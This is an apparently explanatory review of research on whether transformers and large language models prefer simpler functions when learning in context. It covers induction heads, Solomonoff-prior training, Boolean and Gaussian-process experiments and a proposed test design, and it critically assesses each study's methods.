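The circuit in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, which gives an earlier position more weight for each symbol that matches, combines features of the last two methods. D'Angelo and colleagues show that it mixes contexts of every length, but with weights that depend on the prompt. In the simplest case, the weight of contexts with $i$ matching symbols is

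$$\lambda_i=\frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_j \gamma^j K_j},$$

where $K_i$ is the number of such matches in the prompt and $\gamma$ is the multiplier for each matching symbol, minus one. (A position that matches in both symbols also counts as two single matches.) Suppose the multiplier is 10, and a prompt has 100 earlier positions and 40 single matches. The table shows how the weights change with the number of full matches.

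| Full matches | Weight of two-symbol contexts | Weight of one-symbol contexts | Weight of overall frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 20 | 78% | 17% | 5% |

In the last two rows, Katz back-off would put all the weight on two-symbol contexts. The circuit shifts weight to those contexts gradually as full matches become more common. Unlike either classical method, it also uses positions where only the older of the two symbols matches.

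Whether backing off to shorter contexts improves predictions depends on the training tasks. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on order-2 Markov chains with five symbols and chose the transition probabilities in two ways. In the first, they drew the probabilities for each pair of symbols independently, so what followed one pair gave no information about what followed another. The best predictor then counts only the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current pair and adds a constant to each count. In the second, the probabilities for each pair varied around those for its latest symbol, so shorter contexts were also informative.

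The trained models reflected this difference. When the sequences began with a start marker, which lets the circuit add a constant, models trained on independent pairs attended only to full matches and the marker. Models trained on related pairs also attended to partial matches, and did so more strongly when the latest symbol matched than when the older one did. They predicted better than add-constant smoothing with any of the constants tested. The best predictor in this case has no simple formula, so the experiment does not show whether the models backed off by exactly the right amount.

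The architecture did influence the preference in one condition. Without a start marker, models trained on independent pairs could not add a constant, so they used partial matches instead. Their predictions therefore leaned towards short-context statistics that contained no information about the current pair. This had little effect on accuracy, because averaging over many unrelated pairs gives fairly even probabilities, much as adding a constant does.

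### Training on random programs

All these experiments use a narrow family of rules. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, instead generated training sequences with random computer programs. Their starting point is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If one feeds it random bits, a particular program of 10 bits comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and one of 20 bits about once in a million. The probability that the output starts with a string $x$ is then

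$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output on the machine $U$ starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. This distribution is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A Bayes-optimal predictor for such data favours sequences with short programs, so the training tasks themselves favour low Kolmogorov complexity. If a computable source has complexity $K$, the predictor's expected squared error, summed over an infinite sequence, is at most $K\ln 2$.

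No computer can calculate this prior exactly, partly because some programs run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore used a small programming language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes.

Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. All the networks had a lower loss than a rough upper bound on the Solomonoff predictor's loss, which the researchers calculated from shortened versions of the generating programs. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs. Transformers trained on this data also improved slightly on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

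These results show that networks can learn a wide range of computable patterns, but they don't show that networks weight programs by length as the Solomonoff predictor does. Sequences from longer programs would usually be harder for the best predictor too. Networks could be compared exactly with an optimal predictor only in a separate experiment on variable-order Markov chains, for which context-tree weighting is Bayes-optimal. The largest transformer matched context-tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but not on sequences of 1,024.

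The accompanying proof that training leads to the Solomonoff predictor assumes unlimited data and the usual conditions on the network and its training, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic in this case. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's argument that no computable approximation of the Solomonoff predictor can keep any of its optimality properties.

The choice of programming language also matters, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that one can change the probabilities of programs almost at will and still have a universal prior. Changing these probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common in their data.

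Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small departure from the best predictor can matter. Suppose a network's expected log loss on a whole sequence is $\eta$ bits above the minimum. Averaged over the training distribution, this adds at most $\eta\ln 2$ to the total squared error. For a single source with prior probability $w$, however, the total error can be of the order of

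$$\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w} .$$

For a source with a 20-bit program, $w$ is about one in a million. If $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many sources. A network can therefore have almost the lowest possible training loss and still predict complex sources very badly. Training may also fail to remove a bias against these sources, because they contribute so little to the loss.

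### A bound for composed functions

Writers reuse and combine the same operations, although ordinary text does not come from random programs. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, represent this reuse and combination with a grammar that builds documents from operations such as "name the capital of $x$" and "repeat this for several $x$". A document's description length is the number of nodes in the tree that shows how the grammar built it.

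Suppose a prompt lists France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo, and then Italy alone. A rule that repeats "name the capital" fits this prompt and takes only a few nodes. A rule that alternates between capitals and largest cities also fits, but it takes more nodes and is therefore usually less probable under the grammar.

Hahn and Goyal consider an ideal predictor for documents of this kind. They test it on a function $\varphi$ with prompts that contain no examples, one example, and so on, up to $n-1$. On average over the choice of inputs, they prove that

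$$\text{total number of errors}=O\big(R_n+D(\varphi)\big).$$

$D(\varphi)$ is the description length of the function, and $R_n$ is the extra length needed to repeat an operation $n$ times. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate must approach zero as the prompt gets longer. The proof resembles the compression argument for in-context learning. Each error adds to the predictor's log loss on the prompt, and the total loss cannot be much larger than the length of the prompt's shortest description.

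The bound assumes a predictor that matches the training distribution exactly, and a grammar that can express both the function and its repetition. In a plain context-free grammar, $R_n$ is infinite for more than one repetition, so the bound is vacuous. Description length also depends on the grammar. "Name the capital" is short only because the grammar contains it as a building block. If "name the largest city" is also a building block, both functions fit the pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, and their descriptions are equally short.

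Hahn and Goyal tested the theory on transformers with up to 85 million weights. The training documents came from random scripts about a small world of 30 objects and 10 functions, and each test task was a logical formula over these functions. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy on tasks with short formulas but tended to need more examples for longer ones. As the bound predicts, adding functions made the tasks harder, but adding objects did not.

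As with the Boolean functions, these scores measure difficulty, not preference, but they show that the training documents matter. When Hahn and Goyal removed loops from the scripts, the models could no longer learn from examples in the prompt. Removing if-then statements had no noticeable effect, even on tasks whose formulas contained alternatives.

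## Do pretrained language models prefer the simpler function?

Experimenters can give a commercial language model examples of a synthetic function and see which rule its answer follows. This may reveal a preference, but it cannot show whether the training text explains that preference. The training tasks of these models are unknown, so nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal answer to an ambiguous prompt.

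### GPT-4 and the first bit

Deora and colleagues found that their small transformers followed the simpler of two nested classes when the examples came from it. They also tested GPT-4, using prompts that listed labelled strings of five, six or seven bits. One rule copied the first bit, and the other took the majority of three bits. They ran 50 prompts per setting and took GPT-4's most probable token as its answer. In the ambiguous prompts, both rules labelled every example correctly but disagreed on the final query, and GPT-4's answers followed the simpler rule, which copied the first bit.

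Copying labels from similar examples would not produce this result. If a prompt contained every input on which the two rules agree, and ties were broken at random, the label of the most similar example would match the first bit on only half of the queries.

But copying the first bit is simpler than taking the majority of three bits in several ways. It depends on one bit instead of three, its average sensitivity is 1 instead of 1.5, and it takes fewer words to describe. The first bit is also in a conspicuous position, and the model can answer by repeating the first token of the query. The test cannot show which of these properties GPT-4 responded to. Ordinary text probably also contains many more rules about the first item in a list than about the majority of three scattered items, so a predictor with no bias of its own might give the same answers.

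A second set of prompts was meant to show that GPT-4 could also learn the majority rule. It contained only inputs on which the two rules disagree, labelled by majority, and GPT-4 then agreed more often with the majority. However, every label was also the opposite of the first bit. If the majority is taken over the second, fourth and fifth bits, for example, 10100 has the label 0 and 01010 has the label 1. "Reverse the first bit" therefore fits all the examples and gives the majority's answer to the query. GPT-4 could have produced both results without computing a majority, in which case the ambiguous prompts show only that it can find a one-bit rule.

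Taking the most probable token also hides how strong a preference is, because a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. With 50 prompts, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. This test is too weak to support Deora and colleagues' suggestion that the preference may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks.

### Can language models infer such functions at all?

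Some separate evidence suggests that GPT-4 could learn majorities. In 2023, Bhattamishra and colleagues prompted GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B to learn a Boolean function from examples. On conjunctions and majorities of five or seven bits, all three did at least as well as nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar example. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than nearest neighbour. On parity, the models beat random guessing but only roughly matched nearest neighbour. GPT-2, a much smaller model, failed on conjunctions and majorities even with five bits.

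The results for short strings are less impressive than they look. There are only 32 five-bit strings. If all are equally likely and may repeat, a query has a 76% chance of matching one of 45 examples, so a model can often look up the answer. The chance is 30% for seven bits and negligible for 15.

Language models seem to be good at such look-ups. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL and trained only new input and output layers. The model became almost perfect at predicting labels that followed the nearest-neighbour rule. In several training runs, they found 8 to 10 attention heads that put most of their attention on the label of the most similar input. A network of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have learned this mechanism from text. A model that relies on it can predict well without preferring simple functions.

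GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind, the code-guessing game described earlier. Elmoznino and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 version, and explained the rules in the prompt with a worked example. Its cross-entropy loss was higher than that of a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each response in proportion to its frequency in the prompt. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident errors, so overconfidence may explain part of the gap. The task treats all 1.7 million codes alike, so the result reflects the model's ability and not its preference for simplicity.

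Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether language models learn simpler concepts more easily. Their prompts used a made-up word for each concept. In one example, Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which does not count as "bnik of the apples". After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to classify a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, so "less than 5" has one and "between 5 and 10" has three.

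Accuracy fell as complexity rose in all four models, which came from Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 families of 2024. From one operator to five, it dropped from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. (The correlations rest on only five averages per model, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.)

Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate concepts. For example, "more than 5 but not 7" differs from "more than 5" for only one number, so a model that had learned only the simpler concept would score almost perfectly on the more complex one. But their results still measure difficulty rather than preference, since an ideal learner might also do worse on complicated concepts. Testing for a preference would require checking whether the models' wrong answers match a simpler concept that fits the same examples.

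### Smooth and rough functions

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences among functions of continuous inputs in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, given the distance between them. The Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged functions that have no slope at any point, while the squared-exponential kernel produces perfectly smooth ones. Each kernel also has a length scale, which sets how quickly the functions change. At a length scale of 1, outputs at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.905 under the Matérn ½ kernel and 0.995 under the squared-exponential kernel.

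The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models from 2025, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt listed up to 49 noisy points from one function and asked for the output at a new input. The models did more than copy the output of the nearest example, since their errors were well below those expected of that method. As the number of examples grew, their errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression.

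To infer which functions a model favours, the researchers fitted Gaussian processes with several kernels to the examples in each prompt. Each one gives a normal distribution for the new output, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The score of a kernel is the log-likelihood of the language model's prediction $\hat y$,

$$-\tfrac12\Big(\log(2\pi v)+\frac{(\hat y-\mu)^2}{v}\Big),$$

averaged over all prompts. The kernel with the highest score is taken to approximate the model's bias. For functions of one variable, this was Matérn ½, the roughest kernel, even when the examples came from smooth functions. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models gave the same result.

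Akata and colleagues point out that their score is flawed because rough kernels have wider predictive distributions, which penalise large errors less. Suppose both kernels predict 0.50, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the rough one with 0.2. If the language model outputs 0.60, the score is −9.5 for the smooth kernel and 0.6 for the rough one. A model biased towards smooth functions but numerically inaccurate would therefore appear to favour rough ones. The researchers confirmed the problem by replacing the language models with Gaussian processes. Even the predictions of a squared-exponential process on smooth functions scored much higher under Matérn ½.

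To correct for this, they added the same extra variance to every predictive distribution and estimated its size from the data. In the example above, an extra variance of 0.01 would give the smooth kernel a score of 0.88 and the rough one 0.48, reversing their order. With the correction, the language models' predictions also became more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, though they still fitted short length scales better than long ones. The study therefore doesn't establish that language models favour jagged functions of one variable. The preference for short length scales is better supported, and models that favour smooth, slowly changing functions would be expected to show the opposite preference.

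With more input variables, the uncorrected scores favoured smoother kernels. Matérn 1½, which has intermediate smoothness, scored best for two variables, and the squared exponential, the smoothest kernel, scored best for three or four. Akata and colleagues interpret this as a preference for smoother functions in higher dimensions. But for the 8-billion-weight model with four variables, the average score was −0.75 under the smoothest kernel and −0.88 under the roughest. Both are close to −0.92, the score of a prediction exactly at the mean when the variance is 1, as these kernels assume before any examples. The examples were so sparse that they had little effect on the kernels' distributions. When predictions lie close to the mean under every kernel, the narrowest distribution gives the highest score, and the smoothest kernel usually has the narrowest distribution. Differences in width may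 therefore explain this result as well.

### Changing the preference by training

Akata and colleagues also trained language models further on smooth functions of one variable, updating only small matrices added to the model. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce the correct outputs, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for keeping its errors small. The table shows the average log-likelihood per prediction after 2,000 steps, measured under the kernel used for training, a squared-exponential with length scale 8.

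| Qwen-3 model | Test functions | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion weights | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion weights | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion weights | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both shift the models' biases towards the training functions, and that reinforcement learning generalises better. The second conclusion fits the table, since scores rose in all four cases after reinforcement learning but in only one after supervised fine-tuning.

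A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preference changed, though. In the earlier example, moving the answer from 0.60 to 0.58 raises the score by 4.5 under the smooth kernel but by only 0.045 under the rough one, so any gain in accuracy looks like a shift towards smooth functions. The 8-billion-weight model's prediction errors fell after both kinds of training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training improves predictions on smooth functions than that it creates a new preference among functions that fit equally well.

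### When models state their hypotheses

In other tests, language models write down the rules they consider possible. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) generate logic questions with many valid explanations and rate an explanation highly only if it is correct and as simple as possible.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) instead asks models for many different hypotheses that fit the same observations. In one task, the hypotheses are Boolean expressions with two input bits. The paper tests five models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) and two from 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-5 found 61% of the valid expressions with up to three operators, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 59% and Grok-4 found 53%. None of the seven models found any valid expressions with more than three operators.

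Chen and colleagues call this a strong simplicity bias, but the models' limited ability explains part of it. When the prompt asked for expressions with an exact number of operators, Grok-4 found 17% of the complex ones, GPT-5 found only 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still found none.

The result also concerns how functions are written more than the functions themselves. There are only 16 Boolean functions of two bits, so many long expressions compute the same function as a short one. For example, "$x$ AND ($x$ OR $y$)" always equals $x$, but the scoring counts them as different hypotheses. A model that leaves out the longer expression has not necessarily left out a function, and its predictions for new inputs would be the same.

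### Separating the measures of simplicity

A short literature search found no repeat of the first-bit test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would give the same answers as GPT-4. Repeating the test unchanged would leave the same explanations possible, so a new version should include pairs of functions that the measures of simplicity rank differently.

| Functions to compare | Relevant bits | Average sensitivity | Shorter description |
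|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bit 4, or majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 1.5 | Copying |
| Copy bit 4, or test whether bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 0.75 | Copying |
| Parity of bits 1 and 2, or majority of bits 3, 4 and 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 1.5 | About equal |
| Parity of all five bits, or parity of bits 1, 3 and 4 | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 | Parity of all five |

The first pair keeps the original contrast but removes the advantage of the first position. In the second pair, the function with fewer relevant bits is more sensitive. The same is true of the third pair, but neither function is a one-bit rule that the model can follow by copying. In the last pair, the function with the shorter description is more complex by the other two measures. Shuffling the positions between prompts would keep a preference for particular bits from affecting the averages, and using letters as labels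 would prevent the model from answering by repeating a bit.

The model must also be able to infer each function in a pair. To check this, prompts should mix inputs where the two functions agree with inputs where they differ, so that flipping one function's outputs doesn't reproduce the other's. For the second pair, the examples also need equal numbers of both labels, because three random bits are all 1 only an eighth of the time.

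Familiarity is harder to control for. Akata and colleagues cite experiments with ambiguous prompts in which GPT models relied on a text's sentiment rather than on particular words in it. A program that checks for a word is much shorter than one that classifies sentiment, so the models evidently did not use the rule with the shortest program.

An experimenter can limit the influence of the unknown training text by describing both functions in the prompt and saying that a coin flip decided between them. If the examples fit both functions and the choice of inputs gives no clue, each function has a probability of exactly 0.5, which can be compared with the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. With 1,000 prompts instead of 50, the margin of error for the share of answers that follow one function would be about 3 percentage points. Models that reason before answering should be tested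 both with and without that step, since writing out the two rules and checking them may change which one the model follows.
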